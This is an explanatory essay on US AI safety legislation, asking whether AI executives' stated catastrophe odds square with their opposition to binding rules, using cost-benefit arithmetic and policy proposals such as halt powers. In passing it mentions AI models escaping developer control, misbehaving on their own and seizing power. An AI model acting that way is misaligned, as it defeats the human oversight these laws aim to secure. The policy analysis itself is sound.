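# Why AI executives oppose binding safety rules, and whether their reasons fit the risks they state

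## The rules in dispute, the executives, and the risks they have stated

A small group of companies builds the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, known as frontier models. In the United States they are mainly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, and Nvidia supplies much of the industry with chips. Some of the people who run these companies have said publicly that AI could cause a catastrophe, and two of them, Musk and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, have put the chance at ten percent or more. AI executives have also argued for years against laws that would require them to take precautions. They have said that lawmakers would write bad rules and then be stuck with them, that there is not yet evidence of danger, that China would pull ahead, or that only the federal government should legislate. The dispute is over whether someone who puts the chance of catastrophe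 at ten percent could also believe each of these reasons.

A binding rule is a legal duty on AI developers that a public authority can enforce, unlike a voluntary commitment. In late September 2026, President Donald Trump hosted the signing of one such commitment at the White House. According to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a 308-word accord under which advanced labs should follow safety protocols and set up internal teams to monitor their own progress. The White House did not directly answer when a reporter asked how it would check compliance. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, called the accord "no substitute for hard law".

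The European Union's AI Act binds developers of general-purpose models, and several American states have passed their own statutes, but Congress has not. *United States*, a November 2026 survey by the lawyer Tam, describes several bipartisan bills that would impose mandatory duties and reports that none has become law.

### Five kinds of binding rule

The transparency rule is the lightest. A developer must publish its safety procedures and test results and report serious incidents, but no official gains the power to stop a release. Once a company has put its plan in writing, regulators and reporters can compare the plan with what the company does. Even this rule has drawn strong opposition. Utah's HB 286, a Republican legislator's bill from early 2026, would have required the largest developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents to a state office within 15 days, and would have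 given whistleblowers a right to sue. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House wrote to the majority leader of the state Senate on 12 February that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill cleared a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate.

The value of an independent audit depends on what the auditor examines. A compliance audit checks whether the company followed the rules and its own safety plan, so a company with a weak plan may pass easily. An evaluator who tests the model itself can find a danger that the plan never mentioned. Anthropic chose this stronger version in a draft federal bill that it had shared with members of Congress by early November 2026. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), outside evaluators on a Commerce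 Department register would regularly review each developer and its models, and would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of the kinds the draft lists. It also matters who hires the evaluator. In an Associated Press report carried by the Los Angeles Times, Graham Steele, a former assistant secretary of the Treasury, said that evaluators hired by the companies themselves are vulnerable to undue pressure.

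Under pre-deployment approval, a company may not release a model until the model passes required tests, much as a drug maker must wait for approval from the Food and Drug Administration. Under transparency and audit rules, the company releases when it likes and answers for the result afterwards. A duty to test is weaker than approval, though people often confuse the two. A developer can carry out every mandatory test, publish poor results and release the model anyway, unless an official has the power to refuse. Musk has proposed something that resembles approval but does not require an official's permission. In July 2026, in The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), he suggested that rival companies get a week or two with each new frontier model before its release, and that they go to the government only if the developer does nothing about a danger they have found.

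Under a licensing rule, a company above a certain size would need a license to build frontier models at all, and a regulator could revoke it, as regulators can with a bank or the operator of a nuclear plant. In May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a Senate subcommittee for an agency that would license AI efforts above some level of capability and take the license away from those who broke safety standards. In May 2025, he told another Senate panel that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

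The last disputed rule is the power to halt, which would let a public authority order a developer to stop training, releasing or using a model. Proposals differ over who can give the order and on what grounds. Under the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, the Secretary of Commerce could issue an "emergency order" after finding that a developer's activity "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The order could cover a model the developer uses only internally. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu plans to push, would require companies to maintain the technical means to shut their systems down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents.

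Anthropic's draft is much narrower. The Commerce Department would be the only federal agency able to suspend a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington first. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that has escaped its developer's control, and threaten more than $1 billion in damage or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. At the other extreme, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would pause all advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public from it.

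The order from lightest to strictest is only approximate. An emergency power may go unused for years and hardly affect a company that never triggers it, whereas an approval rule delays every release. Governments can also halt a release without any AI statute. The Economist's interviewer reminded Musk that the US government had used the threat of export controls to hold back the wide release of Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities worried officials. Musk replied, "I think they should have that power."

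Most of these proposals exempt nearly everyone. The usual compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which a rule covers a model or its developer, is 10^26 operations. Lawmakers often add a test of company size. Utah's heaviest duties would have fallen on developers that earn at least $500 million a year. According to Baker Botts, the framework behind Anthropic's draft covers only developers that build very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. Neither would apply to a start-up that builds an app on someone else's model.

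### The laws and bills by name

Six measures come up again and again in the argument.

- SB 1047 (California, 2024). State senator Scott Wiener's bill would have obliged developers of the largest models to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.
- SB 53 (California, 2025). Wiener's lighter successor, a transparency rule, has been in force since January 2026. Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents.
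- The RAISE Act (New York). Another law built on published safety plans and incident reports, with effect from January 2027.
- SB 315 (Illinois). It adds an annual independent audit of compliance, starting in 2028.
- SB 813 (California). Senator Jerry McNerney's 2025 bill, as he first drafted it, would have let state-approved private bodies certify developers, who would in return have gained some protection in injury lawsuits. Developers could have declined to take part, which puts the bill at the edge of what counts as a binding rule.
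- The FRONTIER Act (federal, H.R. 9925). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists independent audits, incident reporting and continuing risk assessments among its duties, which grow with the size of the developer.

The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from adding certain duties of their own, which lawyers call preemption. After Democrats won both chambers of the next Congress in November 2026, Trahan began rewriting the bill so that stricter state laws would survive, and Obernolte had not signed on to her changes, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that Senate negotiators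 working on a separate draft wanted a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm), a power to block unsafe models, and an override of state AI laws. An executive's "support" for such drafts is hard to interpret, since a company may want the override far more than the duty.

### Who supports binding federal rules in December 2026

The companies no longer agree on binding rules. Anthropic and OpenAI are asking for federal ones. Anthropic has its draft bill, and *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that Altman called in September for US regulation and a compact between Washington and Beijing. Google has committed to less. Demis Hassabis, who heads its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, proposed in July a regulator run jointly by industry and government, but when reporters asked about the White House accord in October,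 the company pointed to its own testing and its work on industry "norms". Musk accepts government action as a last resort, once rival labs have raised an alarm and the model's maker has ignored it. Meta and Nvidia signed the voluntary accord and have not joined the call for a law. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, wants a single national standard. Its president, Matt Schruers, warned in March that "an overly restrictive approach" could end up in court (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Trump, who can veto whatever Congress passes, wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

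Even when a company asks for a law, its proposal may not fit the risks it has stated. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and it would leave the government only one narrow way to stop a model. Someone who thinks catastrophe is quite likely might find that too narrow, or might think it is the most Congress will pass. Either view needs an argument, as does Musk's preference for peer review.

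### What the executives have said about the odds

A stated catastrophe probability is the chance of an AI disaster that someone has publicly given. The percentage means little without the type of disaster and the period it covers, and speakers often leave out one or both.

| Person | Last number given | Outcome, period and date of that number | Newer or fuller statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25 percent | Things go very badly; no period; September 2025 | "some chance that things will go wrong. But it's not all that high" (September 2026) |
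| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI | 10 to 20 percent | Killer robots wipe out humanity; ten years, in an interviewer's later wording; March 2025 | "It's not zero" (July 2026) |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | No number: none widely reported through 2025 | Named the bad case as "lights out for all of us"; no period; January 2023 | "we need to pace the frontier" (September 2026) |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | No number: declined to give one | Called the risk "non-zero" and probably "non-negligible"; no period; July 2025 | None newer |
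| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | No number: none widely reported through 2025 | None | Wrote that superintelligence will raise "novel safety concerns" (July 2025) |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | No number: none widely reported through 2025 | None | Criticized end-of-the-world talk about AI as damaging (January 2026) |
| Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, now head of his own start-up | Below 0.01 percent | AI wipes out humanity, which he rated less likely than an asteroid doing so; no period; in press reports by April 2024 | None newer |

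"None widely reported" leaves open that an executive may have given a figure in an interview that got little coverage. Executives with no reported figure may still be concerned about the risk. In May 2023 Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

Both of the executives who once gave ten percent or more have since become vaguer. Musk gave his figure of 10 to 20 percent on a podcast with Senator Ted Cruz, which The Singju Post (2025) dates to 17 March 2025. Cruz was still repeating it eighteen months later, according to TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026). When The Economist's editor put the range to Musk in July 2026, he answered that the risk was "not zero", and when she asked again, he talked about the heat death of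 the universe. IBTimes UK's *'Humans Won't Be in Charge in 10 Years'* reported that he had repeated the estimate, but in those exchanges the interviewer supplied the number. In September, someone at the All-In Summit, a technology conference, asked him whether everyone would be dead in ten years. According to the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet, he replied that we will all die some day anyway, but also warned that the dangers would grow unless the industry took more precautions.

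Amodei's shift was more deliberate. He told CNN in September 2026 that he used to talk in "unconditional probabilities" because they were easy to express, and that it was more illuminating to ask which paths lead to good and bad outcomes. His remark that the chance was "not all that high" appears differently in two reports. Hindustan Times' *Could AI kill humans?* printed it as a separate sentence, which reads like his present estimate. NDTV Profit's *Can AI Kill Humans?* ran the words together, so they could equally be his explanation of what the old percentages had meant. It is unclear from either version whether he now puts the chance below 25 percent.

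The switch to paths does not make the overall number go away. An unconditional probability is an average over the paths the world might take, with each path weighted by its likelihood:

P(catastrophe) = P(right path) × P(catastrophe on right path) + P(wrong path) × P(catastrophe on wrong path)

Amodei described the risk on the right path as "very low" and said that on the wrong path it could be higher than 10 percent. He gave no odds on which path the industry will take, and the overall risk depends on them. If, for illustration, the two paths were equally likely and the risk were 1 percent on the right one and 19 percent on the wrong one, the overall risk would be 10 percent. He also counted going too slowly among the wrong paths because, he said, "the wrong people will be in charge of the technology".

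"Things go very badly" covers more than the death of everyone. In a January 2026 essay, summarized in Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*, Amodei's list of possible disasters included AI seizing power, autocratic states using it for repression, and individuals building biological weapons. Humanity could survive any of these. Because extinction is only one way for things to go very badly, it can't be more likely than the broader outcome, and it may be much less likely. Someone could consistently put the broader outcome at 25 percent and extinction at 1 percent. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher made the narrower claim, putting the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10 percent, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.

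The period a risk estimate covers also matters. IBTimes UK reports that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies much of modern AI, sees a roughly 10 percent chance that AI contributes to human extinction over three decades. Spread evenly, that is about 0.35 percent a year. The same 10 percent over one decade would be about 1 percent a year, three times as much, and would leave far less time for any law to take effect.

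The lawmakers have a much smaller event in mind than any of these. Anthropic's draft, which borrows language from California's AI laws, sets the threshold for halting a model at $1 billion in damage or 50 people dead or seriously hurt. An accident of that size could happen even if AI goes well overall. LeCun's estimate of less than one in ten thousand is for the end of humanity, and he could hold it while thinking a billion-dollar cyberattack quite likely.

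## What a ten percent catastrophe probability implies about regulation

Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at ten percent does not have to support every law that promises to lower it. A law may not work, or it may cost more than it saves. A rule is worth having if

p × r × L > C

Here p is the probability of catastrophe without the rule, r is the share of that probability the rule would remove, L is the loss if the catastrophe happens, and C is the cost of the rule, including any delay in AI's benefits. If p is 10 percent and r is 1 percent, the rule lowers the chance of catastrophe from 10 percent to 9.9 percent. The numbers executives have given in public are all estimates of p, while arguments about a particular bill are mostly about r and C.

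### A worked example

If the catastrophe would kill everyone, a rule that cuts its probability by a tenth of a percentage point saves 340,000 lives in expectation, counting only the 340 million people who live in the United States. The rule has a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving all of them and otherwise makes no difference.

American agencies already put a price on averages of this kind. They study how much extra pay workers want for dangerous jobs, or how much people spend on smoke alarms, to estimate what the public will pay for a small cut in the risk of death. The result, the value of a statistical life, is around $10 million. At that price, 340,000 lives are worth $3.4 trillion, or 34 times the cost of a $100 billion rule. To break even, the rule would have to remove only about 0.03 percent of the risk, lowering it from 10 percent to 9.997 percent. Someone who puts p at 0.1 percent would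 need the same rule to remove about 3 percent of the risk.

The $10 million figure comes from small risks, often around 1 in 10,000, and doesn't hold for large ones. Multiplying it by the full 10 percent implies that the average American would pay $1 million for safety, which is more than ten years' income. The break-even rule lowers each person's risk by about 1 in 34,000, so the $10 million figure is reasonable to use there.

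Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, did a similar calculation on more conservative assumptions. Their package of measures covered nuclear war and engineered pandemics as well as AI, and they defined a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They judged that the package would lower the ten-year risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, saving 181,500 American lives in expectation. They valued each life at only $7 million and discounted the total at 7 percent a year, as if the whole benefit came at the end of the decade. The resulting benefit was $646 billion, against a cost of less than $400 billion. The same discounting would raise the break-even r in the worked example from 0.03 percent to about 0.06 percent.

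The weak point in their calculation is the 0.1. They defend it by asking the reader to imagine many worlds like ours and consider whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. Anyone who gives a value of r for an AI bill is making the same kind of judgment.

### When the rule delays useful AI

A safety rule can do more serious harm than costing money. If advanced AI would cure diseases, a rule that postpones it leads to deaths that the AI would have prevented, and those deaths can outweigh a small cut in the risk of catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to make extinction risk a serious subject, now makes this argument. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares the arrival of AI far more capable than humans to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million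 a year.

Suppose that AI would eventually prevent about a tenth of those deaths, so that each year of delay leads to 6 million deaths. A catastrophe would kill about 8 billion people, so a 10 percent chance of one gives an expected loss of 800 million lives. A rule that delayed AI by a year would therefore have to remove about 0.75 percent of the risk to break even, some 25 times the share for a rule that cost $100 billion. The table gives these break-even shares, counting American lives in the first row and lives worldwide in the others.

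| Cost of the rule | p = 10% | p = 1% | p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 0.03% | 0.3% | 3% |
| One month's delay, 500,000 lives | 0.06% | 0.6% | 6% |
| One year's delay, 6 million lives | 0.75% | 7.5% | 75% |
| One year's delay, 62 million lives | 7.8% | 78% | Not possible |

The bottom row assumes that AI would abolish death, and Bostrom's own starting assumptions are nearly that strong. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, so launching at once beats never launching as long as the risk is below 97 percent. Anyone who dies while waiting loses about 1,400 years, so at a risk of 10 percent, a one-year delay would have to cut that risk by about 22 percent to be worthwhile. But to get 40 years, his model gives everyone a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, which would mean 200 million deaths annually, three times the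 real number. With the real death rate, the delay would have to cut the risk by only about 7 percent. He also finds that discounting future years strengthens the case for waiting, unless life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer.

Bostrom's results leave more room for regulation than his starting point suggests. In many settings, the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years, because researchers learn most about safety once they can study the actual system. When he adds safety tests, the best policy is to launch soon if the system passes and wait if it fails. He notes that the tests are valuable only if whoever decides on the launch is willing and able to act on the results. Pre-deployment approval is one way to ensure this. In the preface to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advised readers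 not to fixate on the specific numbers and said he had left out other important factors.

The delay argument also applies only to rules that cause delay. A transparency rule would lead to almost none of these deaths, and a one-month approval process would lead to a twelfth as many as a one-year moratorium.

### Accepting a risk and refusing to reduce it

An executive who believes in a 10 percent risk of catastrophe and still builds AI may think the benefits justify the gamble. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) calculated the highest risk of human extinction a planner should accept in exchange for faster economic growth. His model assumes that AI raises growth from 2 percent a year to 10 percent but carries a one-time chance of killing everyone as soon as people adopt it.

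What a ten percent chance of catastrophe implies about regulation depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with a number called risk aversion. When risk aversion is near 1, doubling income benefits a rich person about as much as a poor one. At 2 or 3, consumption can only make a life so good, and people in rich countries are already fairly close to that limit.

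| Risk aversion | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10%, and death rates halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

At a risk aversion of 2 or more, even infinite wealth doesn't justify a 10 percent chance of extinction. Longer lives can justify it, because the gain and the loss are then both measured in years of life. Someone who believes the risk is 10 percent could therefore defend building AI, mostly on the grounds that it will greatly improve health, as Amodei and others expect.

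This is a defense of building AI, though, not of opposing a safety rule. Jones's planner can only adopt the technology or reject it. Jones notes that investing in safety might lower the risk, and that it might be best to wait until it has. A patient who accepts a 10 percent chance of dying in surgery would still object if the surgeon refused to wash his hands. To oppose the rule, the executive has to argue that it would not lower the risk, or that its drawbacks would outweigh the added safety.

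Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumed a 1 percent risk of extinction over ten years. He supposed that spending could remove at most half of this risk, and that a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. In this case, the best policy was to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which would lower the risk to 0.67 percent.

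Jones's answer of 15.8 percent of GDP a year looks too high for a 1 percent risk. At his figure of $85,000 for average GDP per person, the spending comes to about $134,000 per person over ten years, but the reduction in risk is worth only about $33,000 if a life is valued at $10 million. His draft of March 2025 appears to weigh the benefit against one year of lost consumption, although people would give up consumption in all ten. If the model counted all ten years and nothing else changed, 15.8 percent would be the right answer for a 10 percent risk. The figure is therefore a reasonable guide for the executives who have put the risk at 10 percent or more.

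Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, and in about a third of them the planner should spend nothing to reduce the risk. These were essentially the cases where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. An executive who has put the risk at 10 percent cannot say that it is low, but can still say that spending would do little to reduce it.

Growiec and Prettner, in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), found that even on the lowest expert estimates, society should give up at least 10 percent of its consumption every year to eliminate the risk. They took LeCun's estimate as the lowest and represented it with probabilities of 1 percent. His reported estimate is below 0.01 percent, so their result may not hold for it.

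### The four consistent grounds

Someone who believes that p is at least 10 percent can still consistently oppose a rule by pointing to r, to C, or to a better alternative.

The rule may not reduce the risk, in which case r is zero. The companies it covers may already do what it requires, or the dangerous developers may be out of its reach. Bostrom's list of ways a push for a pause could go wrong includes rules that add cost and bureaucracy and slow useful applications without reducing the real risks. The claim that voluntary commitments are enough is a similar objection, since it implies that a legal duty would add nothing. Anyone who makes that claim should be able to explain why a company that would keep its promise anyway objects to a law requiring the same thing.

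The rule may also raise the risk in another way, making r negative. Bostrom mentions that work could move to less scrupulous developers or to military programs with less oversight, and that chips and algorithms could keep improving during a pause and then produce a sudden jump in AI capabilities. A high p makes this objection stronger. By the same arithmetic, a rule that raised the risk from 10 percent to 10.01 would do $340 billion of damage in the United States, more than three times the rule's $100 billion cost. Someone who believes the risk is high should therefore worry much more about a rule backfiring than about its cost.

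One reason to oppose a binding rule is that a better one, which removes more of the risk or as much at a lower cost, may be available in time. The alternative must also be binding, because someone who would accept a promise instead is really saying that the law adds nothing, and it must take effect before the danger arrives. The strength of this reason depends on the alternative's chance of passing. Suppose a state bill would remove 1 percent of the risk and a federal law would remove 3 percent at similar cost, and passing the first would rule out the second. Holding out for the federal law then makes sense only if it has more than a one in three chance of passing. If both could pass, the federal law is no reason to oppose the state one.

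The cost may also be comparable to the benefit. With p at 10 percent and r at 1 percent, the cost would have to approach $3.4 trillion, about 12 percent of annual US output. Long delays to life-saving technology could cost that much, and so could a temporary pause that became a permanent ban, which Bostrom also lists as a danger.

An executive who puts the chance of catastrophe at ten percent cannot consistently oppose a rule because of ordinary compliance costs. If ten developers each spent $1 billion a year for ten years on auditors, lawyers and paperwork, the total would be $100 billion, as in the worked example, and the rule would still break even at r of about 0.03 percent. Compliance costs would raise the risk if they drove careful developers out of the market and left it to careless ones. But that is a claim about r, and whoever makes it needs evidence about which developers would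 leave.

### Where the test can mislead

A stated probability may already assume future regulation. The p in the inequality is the risk without the rule, but people asked for the chance of catastrophe usually try to predict what will happen, including what governments will do. Jones's model separates the two risks, which are 1 percent with no spending to reduce the danger and 0.67 percent with the optimal amount. An executive who says 10 percent because he expects laws to remove a third of the danger believes the risk without them is 15 percent, so he has more reason to support those laws than the 10 percent figure implies. If he expects a different, stronger law later, the current bill may add little, but then he is relying on that alternative and should say what it is.

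The probability may also cover outcomes short of extinction, as Amodei's 25 percent does. The loss L is then smaller, and the break-even risk reduction r grows in proportion. If the catastrophe killed one American in a hundred, the $100 billion rule would have to remove about 3 percent of the risk instead of 0.03 percent. If the disaster did only $1 billion in damage, the threshold in Anthropic's draft, the rule would cost more than it saved even if it removed the whole risk. Some disasters are also hard to measure in lives lost. A dictatorship that used AI to stay in power permanently might kill few people, but a person could reasonably think it nearly as bad as extinction.

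Many people also distrust expected values when the stakes are enormous. In 2013 Bostrom estimated that lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point was worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström recalls writing in 2016 that he was "extremely uneasy" at the thought of politicians taking that claim literally. Shulman and Thornley give a reason for such unease, arguing that if the loss of all future generations is overwhelmingly bad, then tiny reductions in risk justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now. They do not believe any democracy would accept such a policy.

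The worked example avoids most of this trouble because it counts only Americans who are alive today, and 10 percent is not a tiny probability. But an r of 0.03 percent is tiny, and nobody can measure it. A person who can't tell whether a rule would lower the risk by 1 percent or raise it by 1 percent should put its expected effect near zero, and then a low break-even point doesn't justify the rule. The low figure does answer the objection that the rule costs too much, which leaves the question of whether it helps or harms.

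Other doubts about cost-benefit analysis are less helpful to opponents of rules. In *How much should we pay to avoid the tiny risk*, Ronald Bailey describes a dispute between two economists over climate change. Martin Weitzman argued that some disasters would be so terrible, however unlikely, that cost-benefit analysis should not apply to them. William Nordhaus replied that this was true only if societies were so averse to risk that they would spend unlimited amounts to avoid them. Rose-Ackerman, in *The Limits of Cost/Benefit Analysis When Disasters Loom*, considers the method least adequate for policies meant to prevent disasters, and she wants governments to ask the public about them. Häggström criticizes Bostrom for never mentioning consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Weitzman's view would justify more precaution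 than the inequality does, while Rose-Ackerman and Häggström would give the public a larger say. Someone who ignores very small probabilities could dismiss a rule that lowers the risk by 1 in 34,000, but could not dismiss one that lowers it by a percentage point on that ground.

Finally, an executive could sincerely believe in a 10 percent risk, see that a rule would reduce it, and still oppose the rule because it would hurt the company. The inequality adds up costs and benefits for everyone, while a company pays most of the cost of complying with a rule and gets little of the benefit. Jones calls these side effects of the labs' actions "huge externalities" and thinks the outcome without intervention is almost certainly inefficient. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* adds that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take bigger risks than would make sense for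 humanity. Bostrom lists glory, profit and influence among the reasons someone might have for hurrying.

Inconsistency and insincerity are different charges. A position is inconsistent if its parts cannot all be true, as when someone puts the risk at 10 percent, agrees that a rule would cut it by a hundredth, and rejects the rule over a few billion dollars in paperwork. A person is insincere if he doesn't believe what he says. The executive who complains about paperwork may be sincere but never have calculated the expected loss, while one who warns that a rule would backfire may be consistent but have chosen that argument because it sounds better than profit. People can also come to believe what suits them, which is called motivated reasoning. Häggström suspects Amodei of this, and thinks that glory and ambition drive him more than money, but Häggström's evidence is mainly the tone of an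 essay.

The inequality can show that a position is inconsistent, but not whether the person holding it is sincere. Judging sincerity requires looking at what people do, such as whether they stop opposing a bill once lawmakers remove the part they objected to.

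## The argument that early rules will lock in mistakes

Opponents of early rules argue that nobody yet knows which tests reveal a dangerous AI model, so a law written now will probably require the wrong ones. They add that legislatures seldom fix the laws they pass, so companies will spend heavily for years to meet the wrong requirements, with little gain in safety. This persistence of a badly designed rule is called lock-in. In the earlier inequality, the argument amounts to a claim that r, the share of the risk a rule removes, is small and will stay small, so someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at ten percent can consistently make it.

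Three letters against California's SB 1047 each used part of this argument. In its *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, accepted that government had a role in regulating AI but called the bill's requirements "premature". Eight days later, the Software & Information Industry Association and the Consumer Technology Association (2024) explained why they also thought so. They wrote that the bill assumed there were standards for measuring the risk of misuse and error, but that none existed because the science of measurement was still in its infancy. They wanted companies to keep working on standards with the AI Safety Institute, a federal body that had no power to compel companies to act.

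ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* reports that Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups, objected to the bill's fixed numbers in a letter signed by more than 140 companies. It warned that "specific metrics" could quickly become arbitrary as new models came out. It also complained that other terms were so vague that judges could read them however they liked. Each complaint may be fair about a different clause. But precise clauses go out of date and general ones leave companies unsure what to do, so anyone who raises both objections ought to say how precise a clause should be.

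*Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei's June 2026 essay, gives the most careful version of this argument in explaining why Anthropic asked only for transparency rules in 2025. In 2023 and 2024, the company could see that AI might one day help people make biological weapons, or misbehave on its own, but not what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. Amodei thought there was a high risk that a law written then would impose pointless requirements and miss the real dangers. He believes the evidence has since arrived, and he now asks for mandatory testing and a government power to block releases.

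### Collingridge and Hayek

Amodei supports his argument with two older ideas. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the first in 1980. Early in a technology's life, people do not know enough about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Businesses have grown up around the technology by then, and they defend it.

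Opponents of early rules usually cite only the first half of this dilemma, that early ignorance is a reason to wait. They leave out that control gets harder over time, which is a reason to start. According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge wanted societies, instead of waiting, to keep several technical options open, prefer decisions they could correct, and manage how entrenched a technology becomes. He also thought that many small units of production left more room to change course than a few very large ones that depend on specialized, expensive infrastructure. Frontier AI, with a handful of developers and enormous data centers, is close to what he warned against.

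The second idea comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that much of the knowledge an economy runs on is scattered among millions of people. A shipper knows which steamer is sailing half empty, and an estate agent knows which house is about to come up for sale. No central board can collect such facts in time, because they do not fit into statistics. Amodei concludes from this that regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated trade-offs, and so write rules that are both burdensome and ineffective.

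Hayek's argument is a strong objection to letting a ministry decide how hospitals or law firms may use AI, since people on the spot know things the ministry can't. It is weaker against safety tests for frontier models. Whether a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen is a scientific question, and Hayek conceded that well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge, though he added that choosing them was itself a problem. Hayek's shipper also bears the losses from his own mistakes, whereas market prices don't reflect the harm a developer does by exposing strangers to a small chance of death.

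The practical difficulty is that a few companies know far more about their models than officials do. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) still supports binding rules. It assumes that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, that regulators have limited expertise, and that developers' incentives do not match the public interest. It concludes that regulators should mostly set broad duties at first and check closely how companies meet them. An official who could not have designed a good test may still be able to see that a company's own test is poor.

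### What the 95 percent remark supports

Amodei's evidence for the lock-in argument comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary plan for adding safeguards as its models become more capable. In a footnote, he says Anthropic has seen the problem several times in its own frameworks. If the company commits to a fixed list of requirements for future models, "a very likely outcome" is that unimportant ones take up 95 percent of its compliance effort, while the list omits some of the biggest risks. The 95 percent figure is his estimate. He does not say which requirements proved unimportant, which risks the company had missed, or whether anyone tracked the time spent.

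The remark still deserves some weight, because Anthropic had every reason to write a good list and knew its own models better than any regulator. But it also undercuts the appeal to Hayek. If the people closest to the technology could not write the list either, the problem is that nobody can foresee the risks, and leaving the list to the companies would not solve it.

Of the two problems in the remark, missing the biggest risks is much worse than imposing useless requirements. Suppose a perfectly drafted law would have cost $5 billion, and useless requirements raise the bill to $100 billion, so that 95 percent of the money is wasted. As in the earlier worked example, a $100 billion rule needs to remove only 0.03 percent of a ten percent extinction risk to break even. The waste is annoying, but the rule can still be worth its cost. If the rule misses the biggest risks, however, r, the share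 of the risk it removes, may fall to almost nothing.

Waste can also increase the danger if safety staff are scarce. If a company has 100 safety researchers and a law takes up the time of 40, then at Amodei's ratio 38 of them would be doing work of little value. If they would otherwise have been studying the danger nobody had listed, the law would make the company less safe. Someone who believes the risk is ten percent should take this possibility seriously, but it assumes that the company can't hire more people and that those 38 would otherwise have done something more useful.

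Amodei adds that a company can revise a voluntary framework much more easily than a legislature can revise a law. That is true, and it means a company can drop a requirement whether the requirement is useless or just expensive.

### Clauses that can change

A law would freeze a technical test if it required developers to evaluate every model with one named protocol. Schuett and colleagues give nearly this example of a specific rule, and say such rules are easy to enforce but soon become outdated and encourage box-ticking. The main laws in force or about to take effect don't do this. SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave the content of safety plans to developers. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires evaluations with standardized protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", so the required evaluations change as the science advances.

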